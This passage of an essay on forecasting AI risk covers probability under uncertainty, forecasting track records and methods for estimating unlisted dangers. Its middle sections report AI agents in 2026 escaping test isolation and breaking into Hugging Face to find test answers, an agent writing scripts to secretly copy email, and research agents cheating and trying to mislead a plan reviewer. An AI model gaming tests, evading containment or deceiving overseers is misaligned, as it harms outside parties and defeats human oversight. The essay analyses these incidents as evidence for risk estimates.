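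Another defence of Cowen is that a specific disaster is only one of very many possible outcomes. Alexander applied this to the starship, whose aliens might be scientists or missionaries, might want to buy uranium, or might have died long ago. But counting possibilities can't give the risk, because they are neither equally likely nor equally specific. If it could, a list of a hundred possibilities, with the aliens killing everyone in only one, would put the risk at 1%, and thinking of more possibilities would lower it further.

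The defence works against a specific scenario but not necessarily against a broad outcome, as a lottery with 1,000 tickets shows. The claim that ticket 417 will win has a 0.1% chance of being true, but the claim that an even-numbered ticket will win has a 50% chance, even though each even ticket is as unlikely to win as ticket 417. A scenario in which an AI releases engineered germs in 2030 is like a single ticket, and Cowen is right that people shouldn't expect it to come true in detail. But "AI causes human extinction" covers every scenario that ends that way, and those could be a small or a large share of all possible scenarios.

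Many pessimists think the share is large. *Wizards and prophets of AI* summarizes their argument that the superior intelligence is always in control, so people will lose control once AI is more intelligent than they are. If that is correct, the particular events that lead there don't matter much. The argument needs a further step, because losing control doesn't have to mean dying, and people may keep some advantages over a more intelligent system.

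Pessimists can also use the counting argument to support their own view. A future in which people flourish is just as specific as one in which they die, and almost every possible arrangement of the atoms on Earth contains no people. Doom looks nearly certain if we count arrangements of atoms and very unlikely if we count stories about aliens, so neither count is a sensible basis for a fallback figure.

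### Choosing without a figure

Some people would prefer to give no probability. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, describes situations in which people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The paper *Knightian Uncertainty* notes that this tempts people to use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. For a radical agnostic, the rule would seem to favour holding AI back, the opposite of what Cowen recommends. That would no longer hold if she thought the world could also end without AI.

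*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. One objection is that someone could then block any project by naming a large enough disaster, however unlikely. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is true of many experts' estimates, but it doesn't help a reader who thinks those estimates come from unsound arguments. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that nobody has a good theory of how small a probability must be before people may ignore it.

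### Why the two sides talk past each other

Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, thought part of the dispute was a misunderstanding about what people mean by a probability. His *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) describes two conventions for stating one. Under *inside view norms*, people report what their model of the world implies, without adjusting for gaps in the model that they can't account for directly. Under *Knightian norms*, they adjust for those gaps first. Under the second convention, a person who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because her imagination is a poor guide to such things.

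Suppose a researcher says that the risk from AI is 90%, meaning that her model implies this figure. Her listener assumes that she has already allowed for the model being wrong, and he objects that nobody could be so sure about something so unprecedented. She replies that she has thought about it for years and sees hardly any way for people to survive, which makes her sound even more overconfident to him. They spend the conversation arguing about whether anyone can predict the future, so he never hears her reasons.

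The formula shows that they might not disagree. If both think the model has a 50% chance of being unsound and both have a fallback figure of 10%, their overall estimates are both 50%. She is reporting P(X given A), but he takes it to be P(X). Ngo wrote that his debate with Yudkowsky kept going wrong in this way.

Ngo advises making claims that a listener can discuss regardless of his views on unknown factors. The researcher could say that she sees very few plausible ways to survive, or that her figure is 90% before any allowance for the limits of her model. Ngo also explains that someone can estimate how much to doubt a model, even if she can't say what might be wrong with it, by looking at the kind of evidence behind it, such as how many successful predictions it has made.

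Sometimes the doubt is about the question itself. Someone in 1823 who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have compared it with every known science and still missed the answer, which Ngo says was computer science. An honest forecast might therefore have three parts, such as 50% for catastrophe, 20% for safety and 30% unknown. Ngo admits that he and others often add the unknown part to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. The stated risk is then 50% if the pessimists have to prove their case and 80% if the optimists do. In the formula, this sets the fallback figure at 0% or 100% without giving a reason.

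Better wording wouldn't end the whole dispute. One commenter thought Cowen disagrees with Yudkowsky about method, because Cowen believes that letting people act on their own judgement when facing the unknown has served civilization well. Ngo accepted that such deep disagreements exist, but doubted that they would matter much once people discussed the details.

Another commenter said that expecting to be wrong made him more pessimistic. If researchers can't predict basic things, such as when an AI system will understand its own situation, he thought they were unlikely to make it safe. Someone replied that doubting a model is reassuring only if a person has other reasons to expect a good outcome, and said he had none. Both would still estimate a high risk without their models, so persuading them that the models were unsound would hardly lower their estimates.

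In a comment that Cowen reprinted on Marginal Revolution (2023), Ngo agreed that people worried about AI should have written more formal papers but doubted that people would learn much from a formal model. Such a model could make P(X given A) more precise, but a reader who distrusts its assumptions would still need a fallback figure from another source.

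## What surprises in AI have shown so far

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. An event counts as a surprise only if it differs from a forecast or a description of a danger that somebody wrote down beforehand. Without a written record, people can easily convince themselves that they expected the event, or that nobody could have.

The forecasts cover what AI systems can do in tests, how much they help people with real work, and whether people can control them. These three kinds of forecast need separate tallies, because a system that passes a mathematics test years earlier than forecast isn't necessarily more useful to a business or harder to control.

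### Test scores

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters entered a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

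These four results are weaker evidence than they look, because all four probably reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Each outcome is two to four times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the four outcomes together would be about 65 times as likely.

Unlike solar panels, two other remedies for climate change fell well short of the forecasts. The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

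The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of experts about AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved three of the same problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts underestimated the best score, but it is hard to tell how far they misjudged the underlying ability.

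People who already expected rapid progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes AI Digest's survey of 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

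| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest problems (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
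| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters made their largest error about test results in hacking. Some had not extended the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The surprising software result may reflect flaws in the test rather than AI's abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of those could not score above 84%, however good it was at repairing software.

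AI 2027, the scenario that Buterin criticized, predicted even faster progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

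One of the grades depended on an error in the group's published graph, which forecast how quickly AI would become able to complete longer programming tasks. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a curve that the group's model actually implied, so it was not a surprise.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. The group had by then dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the new grade is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

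AI capabilities have advanced faster than superforecasters expected but more slowly than AI 2027 predicted, so the direction of the surprise depends on the forecast. People who relied on the superforecasters have less time to prepare defences than they thought, and those who relied on AI 2027 have more.

A single wrong input can spoil a detailed model, as an older forecast shows. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used spending on computers, the price of computing and improvements in methods to estimate when AI would match human abilities. According to Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra got the spending and prices about right but expected methods to improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes methods 3.7 times as efficient and the second makes them 243 times as efficient. Her 30% figure came mainly from a paper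 about an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had admitted that she was less sure of the rate of improvement than of any other input.

### Real work

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 to test whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task.

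The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%, although both groups knew the design of the trial and could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, partly by watching 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five. Several were specific to the setting, such as the developers' extremely good knowledge of their projects and the projects' high standards. The trial was also small, and the confidence interval for the added time ran from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) therefore preferred the more modest conclusion that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. It suspected that the simpler headline "AI slows down developers"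 might not be true.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. Many developers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured.

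By 2026 the best evidence came from surveys, although the first trial had shown that people's own estimates can be unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically reported that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the increase in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Developers in that trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey participants overestimated theirs by as much, which nobody has checked, the reported threefold increase would really be about twofold.

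Revenue was a surprise in the other direction. The 421 forecasters expected the three companies' revenue to grow quickly, but it was nearly twice their estimate. One participant wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Customers may pay for a tool before they know how much it helps them, so revenue doesn't measure usefulness directly. But it funds larger AI systems and gives companies a reason to hurry.

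The slowdown in the first trial was good news about one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. If AI helps researchers less than expected, this route takes longer, but any help that AI gives to safety research would also come later. The trial's result also overlaps with the grading of AI 2027. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025 because METR had not yet published the trial. Someone who counts both the trial and the scenario's low grade for research speed is partly counting one surprise twice.

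### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during cybersecurity evaluations at the company in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past the controls that separated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

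The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to help them pass the test and had no malicious aim. In an independent analysis published in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

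Anthropic was also affected. It disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that had been set up wrongly, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The simulation harmed no one, but it suggests that the newer model was more likely to carry out such attacks under the same conditions.

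On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, which Hindustan Times also describes. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to someone with no right to see it, but it never ran them. OpenAI was not sure of the cause but thought it might be training meant to protect models from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a remedy for one danger helped to create another, whereas the NASA study's argument for using a margin ratio relies on the assumption that remedies usually protect against more than one danger.

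### Known dangers or unknown ones?

People had named the general danger before any of this happened. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework tracked cybersecurity and model autonomy as two of its four risk areas, and Epoch AI's summary of the autonomy category includes models that avoid being shut down. The 421 forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity from low to medium by the end of 2025, and a 65% chance for autonomy. OpenAI raised both ratings. AI 2027 had also predicted that training a model to write code and browse the web would make it a good hacker. When the AI Futures Project graded that prediction in early 2026, it wrote that AI was very good at helping people hack, but that nobody knew how well it could hack alone.

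The behaviour behind the breach had also appeared in OpenAI's own research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them. NASA had similarly seen problems with the Space Shuttle's O-rings and foam before they led to fatal accidents.

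This makes the July breach look like an underappreciated risk. The framework did not give a probability for such an event, so nobody can show that OpenAI's estimate was too low. But OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards on a network from which agents could reach the internet, and it probably would not have done so if it had thought a breach likely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards in its products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. OpenAI therefore already had at least part of the remedy but was not using it in the test the agents escaped from.

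Whether the breach counts as an unknown risk depends on how narrowly the analyst defines each risk, as with the kind of pipe break that nobody imagined. The list included "a model uses its hacking skills on outsiders", but "hundreds of agents work together to break into another company to do well in a test" is much more specific. The broad description was enough for a company deciding what to protect, because stronger isolation would have helped whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

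The incidents should raise the estimated probability of some steps on a route to catastrophe and may lower it for others. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance that agents would escape from a test within a year at 10%. If they escaped, she thought there was a 30% chance that they would go unnoticed for a long time, and if that happened, a 1% chance of catastrophe. Together these gave the route a risk of 0.03%. After July she raises the chance of escape to 90%, which brings the risk to 0.27%. If companies respond with better monitoring and she cuts the chance of agents going unnoticed to 10%, the risk falls to 0.09%, which is still three times her original estimate.

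She has learned much less about the last step. No incident came close to catastrophe, and the behavior of agents trying to pass a test is weak evidence of what agents with a more dangerous aim would do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell nevertheless calls these events a "significant loss of control" and warns that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. His description fits the definition used by a United Nations scientific panel, that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, though an event can meet that definition and still be easy to recover from.

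Whether biological risks appear greater or smaller than expected also depends on what people measure. The 421 forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI, assessing its own models, would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high by the end of 2025, and it did. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured what people managed to do with AI, beginners using it did much worse than forecasters had predicted.

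### Good news about alignment

Some people think alignment has gone better than the early pessimists expected, because chatbots mostly follow instructions and refuse many dangerous requests. They may be right, but this is hard to check without a written forecast of how well particular methods would work on such systems. Yudkowsky's main prediction is about systems strong enough to overpower humanity, so good behaviour by today's chatbots doesn't contradict it, though it is evidence against any prediction that chatbots would be impossible to steer at all.

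A commenter on the grading of AI 2027 noticed that people can check predictions about test scores and revenue every year, but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Surprises about alignment are therefore more likely to be recorded when they are bad.

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a more measurable result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deceiving users, flattering them or seeking power. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour, and used the scores to choose what to try next. They worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours on each problem.

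The agents made progress on all ten problems. The best method for each also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

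The optimizer's curse explains part of that lead. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, and if 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would overstate that method's quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of the measurement error. The human researchers also had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The results on unseen tests are better evidence that the methods work, because the agents could not use those tests to choose what to try.

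In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent used about 2,400 training examples to raise the model's score in a safety audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. If less capable models can help to align more capable ones, developers can use them to continue safety work as systems improve. Human researchers would have little time to do all of that work themselves if progress is as rapid as forecasts like the AI Futures Project's suggest.

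The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from cheating. They warn that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast for this experiment, so the result is good news but not strictly a surprise. The agents need a test that measures the bad behaviour, and Chen and colleagues point out that no such test exists for new or very rare failures. They also expect that harder failures may appear only in work lasting several days. Safety methods would then take longer to test and might improve more slowly than abilities. The result is therefore a reason to lower risk estimates for dangers that people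 can already measure, but it provides little reassurance about dangers missing from risk models.

### The pauses of 2026

The incidents led companies to slow down. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other work, including training, in which its most capable models used tools, and it later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

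Many forecasts of AI progress did not account for pauses like these. The AI Futures Project said in August that its predicted dates assume progress as fast as is technically possible. Its members had not thought much about slowdowns before then, and some had explicitly left them out. The forecasts were about what would happen without a pause, so the pauses do not show that they were wrong. But a reader who treats the dates as an overall estimate of when dangerous systems will arrive is ignoring pauses, a remedy that companies have already used.

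The idea had already appeared in the less gloomy ending of AI 2027, in which the leading company slows down after finding evidence that its AI is misaligned. Schubert's account of sleepwalk bias also predicts that people will do more to avoid a visible danger than forecasters expect, and the pauses are some evidence for this. They happened soon after accidents that everybody could see. The Montreal Protocol and the Shuttle repairs also suggest that people are most likely to act at such times.

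It is less clear how much the pauses reduced the risk. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and a company that stops alone may give its competitors time to catch up. The August pause did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work at their own expense, so Hindustan Times is too harsh when it complains that AI companies often call for a slower pace but never seem to follow through. However, neither company showed that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position. A forecaster could reasonably raise their estimate of the chance that companies will respond to a clear warning, without assuming that the response will last long enough.

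### What a record without a catastrophe can show

Faster progress in AI doesn't necessarily increase risk. If better AI raises the thief's chance of obtaining the invented technology from 50% to 70% but cuts the defences' chance of failure from 40% to about 29%, the risk from the theft route is still 4%. A tally of test scores can't show which of the two chances changed more. The Cybench result is especially hard to interpret, because the same skill helps attackers break into systems and defenders find flaws to repair.

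The tournament provides a more direct check on whether good forecasters of AI progress agree about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants by their accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and compared their estimates of existential risk by the end of the century. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

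The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence either way. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years, an optimist thinks there is a 5% chance, and each spreads the risk evenly. The pessimist would give two years without a catastrophe a probability of about 95.5%, and the optimist would give them about 99.7%. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should raise their probability that the optimist is right only from 50% to 51% after those two years.

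The next group of tournament questions will not resolve until 2030, and most participants thought an existential catastrophe before then very unlikely. Evidence about the steps that could lead to one can accumulate faster. Breaches, near misses, failed attacks and successful repairs happen often enough for researchers to count them, and each can show which safeguard failed or held.

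## Estimating dangers that are not on the list

A forecaster can use incident records to correct the probabilities on her list, but not to measure the risk from routes she never listed. In experiments, people usually give too little probability to an "other" row like the one Kaplan and Garrick suggested. Forecasters have at least four ways to choose a better figure, and these can produce very different totals from the same list.

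### Out of sight

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) studied how people read a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had six named branches (the battery, the starting, fuel and ignition systems, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 delays caused by cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many came from each branch (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

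Students who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of the delays under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, which the first group had given a total of 39%. To be consistent with the first group, the second should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but it put only 14.0% there. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches and gave "all other problems" 22.7%, when it should have given 61.1%. Most of the missing share went to the named branches that remained. For example, the second group gave the battery 43.2%, compared with 26.4% in the first group.

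In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. An incomplete list can therefore make both the missing part and the whole danger look smaller.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did somewhat better. They gave "all other problems" 6.0% with the full tree and 21.5% with a shortened one, which should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, but the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved only 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, so chance may explain some of that difference. Still, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who know more about a subject are less biased, though they still don't adjust enough.

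These experiments compare one group's answers with another's rather than with repair records, so they show that people are inconsistent, but not that 46.8% is the true share of the missing causes.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to people's estimates, and that unclear branches can add to it. This is a serious problem for a new technology, because people can't rely on memory to think of accidents that haven't happened yet.

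### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general explanation of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain *support*, the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

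A detailed description usually gets more support than a vague description of the same thing. Suppose the listed causes of an accident have a support of 6, and three unlisted causes would each have a support of 2 if someone named them. If all three were named, the listed causes would get 6/12, or 50%, of the total support. But if the three are grouped as "everything else" with a support of only 3, the listed causes get 6/9, or 67%.

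Doctors make this mistake too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease, and gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Appendicitis is a well-known cause of such pain, so the first group probably knew of it but gave it less weight when it wasn't on the list.

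Strong evidence for the listed possibilities makes the problem worse. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997), 115 people learned that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology and had taken a particular course. They judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but nearly everyone's came to more. The totals were higher when the course fitted all four majors well, as statistics does, than when it fitted them badly, as physics does. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people with strong evidence for one possibility consider the others in less detail. If they are right, a thorough study of the theft route could lead readers to neglect the unlisted routes, even though the study contains no evidence against them.

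Support theory can also explain why risk estimates might be too high. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv considered a patient who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, such as dying in hospital or living for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each outcome looked more likely when its alternatives were left vague. A typical risk model describes the routes to catastrophe in detail and treats safety as whatever is left. Its readers may give the unlisted routes too little weight compared with the listed ones and still overestimate catastrophe relative to safety.

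An analyst can reduce both errors by spelling out how things could go well as carefully as how they could go badly. She can also ask experts how many of 100 similar projects would end in disaster instead of asking for a probability, because *Support Theory* reports that people are more consistent when they judge frequencies.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science faced the same problem when they tried to use probability to compare theories. The true theory may be one that nobody has thought of, so the list needs a final entry, the *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the others is true. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that scientists should leave some probability for this entry.

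The probability of an unlisted danger is hard to estimate and even harder to update. To learn from evidence, a forecaster has to know how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis. Suppose a technology develops a strange fault. Before the fault, the forecaster thought there was a 20% chance of an unlisted defect, and she thinks the fault had only a 1% chance of occurring without one. If an unlisted defect would produce such a fault 10% of the time, she should now be 71% sure that there is one. If it would do so only 0.1% of the time, she should be about 2% sure. She can't tell which of these answers is right without knowing what the defect is.

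Shimony's approach also has trouble when somebody thinks of a new hypothesis. The obvious method is to take its probability from the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 20% and each new hypothesis takes five percentage points, four discoveries use it up. The philosopher John Earman objected that later theories would start with smaller and smaller probabilities. But a safety team that keeps finding new routes to disaster has, if anything, reason to expect more of them.

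Another philosopher, Kyle Stanford, argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the catch-all deserves a lot of weight in fundamental science. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, only for later scientists to replace it with one that fitted the earlier evidence equally well. Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including those of Charles Darwin and Francis Galton. His argument is stronger for a technology whose builders don't fully understand how it works than for a car, which has a limited number of parts that mechanics have repaired for a century. But even for a poorly understood technology, we can't use the history of heredity to calculate how much weight the catch-all should get.

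The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study what they call *awareness growth*, in which a person comes to consider a possibility that had never occurred to her. They argue that this can reasonably change how probable the older possibilities are relative to one another, which some theorists deny. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He considers whether the two are just friends or having an affair, and he suspects an affair until somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him. The new idea makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

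Adding a row to a risk model can also change the estimates in existing rows. Suppose an analyst realizes that a careless employee might publish the design of the invented technology. If this makes her doubt the company's security in general, she should also raise the probability of theft. The "other" row therefore can't cover everything that a new discovery might change.

### An entry for the unforeseen

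The simplest method is to give unlisted dangers a probability directly. Toby Ord did this in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His table gives AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and unforeseen dangers from human activity another 1 in 30. The human-caused dangers he lists together come to about 15%, so his estimate for unforeseen dangers is roughly a fifth as large.

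This method requires only a guess, which readers can replace if they disagree. But a historical example Ord gives suggests that his guess may be low. He points out that if scientists in 1930 had tried to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the dangers in his book. By his estimates, the risks missing from their list were several times as large as the ones on it. If he had set his estimate for unforeseen dangers equal to the combined risk from the dangers he lists, his total would have been nearly 28%.

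A defender of Ord's figure could answer that hardly anyone was looking for existential risks in 1930, and many researchers are now. That is a good reason to think today's list is more complete, but it doesn't show how much more complete.

Ben Garfinkel explains that such disputes are hard to settle because evidence and arguments have a limited effect when a risk is difficult to analyse. People's final estimates therefore depend heavily on where they started. His own first guess for poorly understood dangers was around 10%. He suspects that some people who are very worried about AI start not far from 50%, while he and others start low and expect to be persuaded to go higher. Unforeseen dangers are an extreme case, because nobody can collect evidence about a danger they haven't thought of.

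Analysts can at least find some of the unlisted dangers before guessing at the risk from the rest. They can start with the common ways experts overlook routes to disaster, which Slovic and colleagues list. Experts may, for example, treat safeguards as independent when one accident could disable them all. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Experts may also forget that people react to protection. Levees made floods rarer, but they encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rose.

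### A ratio from past systems

A forecaster can also measure how much risk earlier models of other technologies missed, as the NASA study of rockets and reactors did with its margin ratios. The forecaster can then base an estimate for a new technology on that record instead of a guess.

Benjamin and colleagues say their ratios do not apply if the known risk comes from a partial model that deliberately leaves out important sources of danger. The known risk must also agree with results from similar systems that have long operating records and full models of their own. A five-row table for an invented technology meets neither condition. The people who wrote it may have missed more dangers than rocket engineers do, or included so many speculative ones that a large ratio would be absurd.

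The NASA ratios cover underappreciated risks, such as those behind both Shuttle losses, as well as unlisted ones. A forecaster who has already raised her estimates for listed risks after a series of near misses should therefore use a smaller ratio.

Forecasters can sometimes account for unforeseen dangers with a simple count of past failures. According to Slovic and colleagues, engineers typically did not calculate the chance that a new dam would fail, although about 1 in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. That figure includes failures from causes nobody foresaw, so a forecaster who starts from it doesn't need to add an allowance for them. Forecasters have no such figure for a technology with no record of catastrophe.

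### Counting incidents that happened once

A list of past incidents can show how often new types still turn up. The method comes from Alan Turing, who used it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next item will be of a new type is

P(new type) = N₁ / N

The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents so far. If a company has recorded 40 incidents and ten of them are the only one of their type, that chance is about 25%.

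We can see why this works by removing each incident from the list in turn and checking whether the other 39 include one of the same type. Ten of the 40 are the only incidents of their type, so each would have been new to someone who had seen the other 39.

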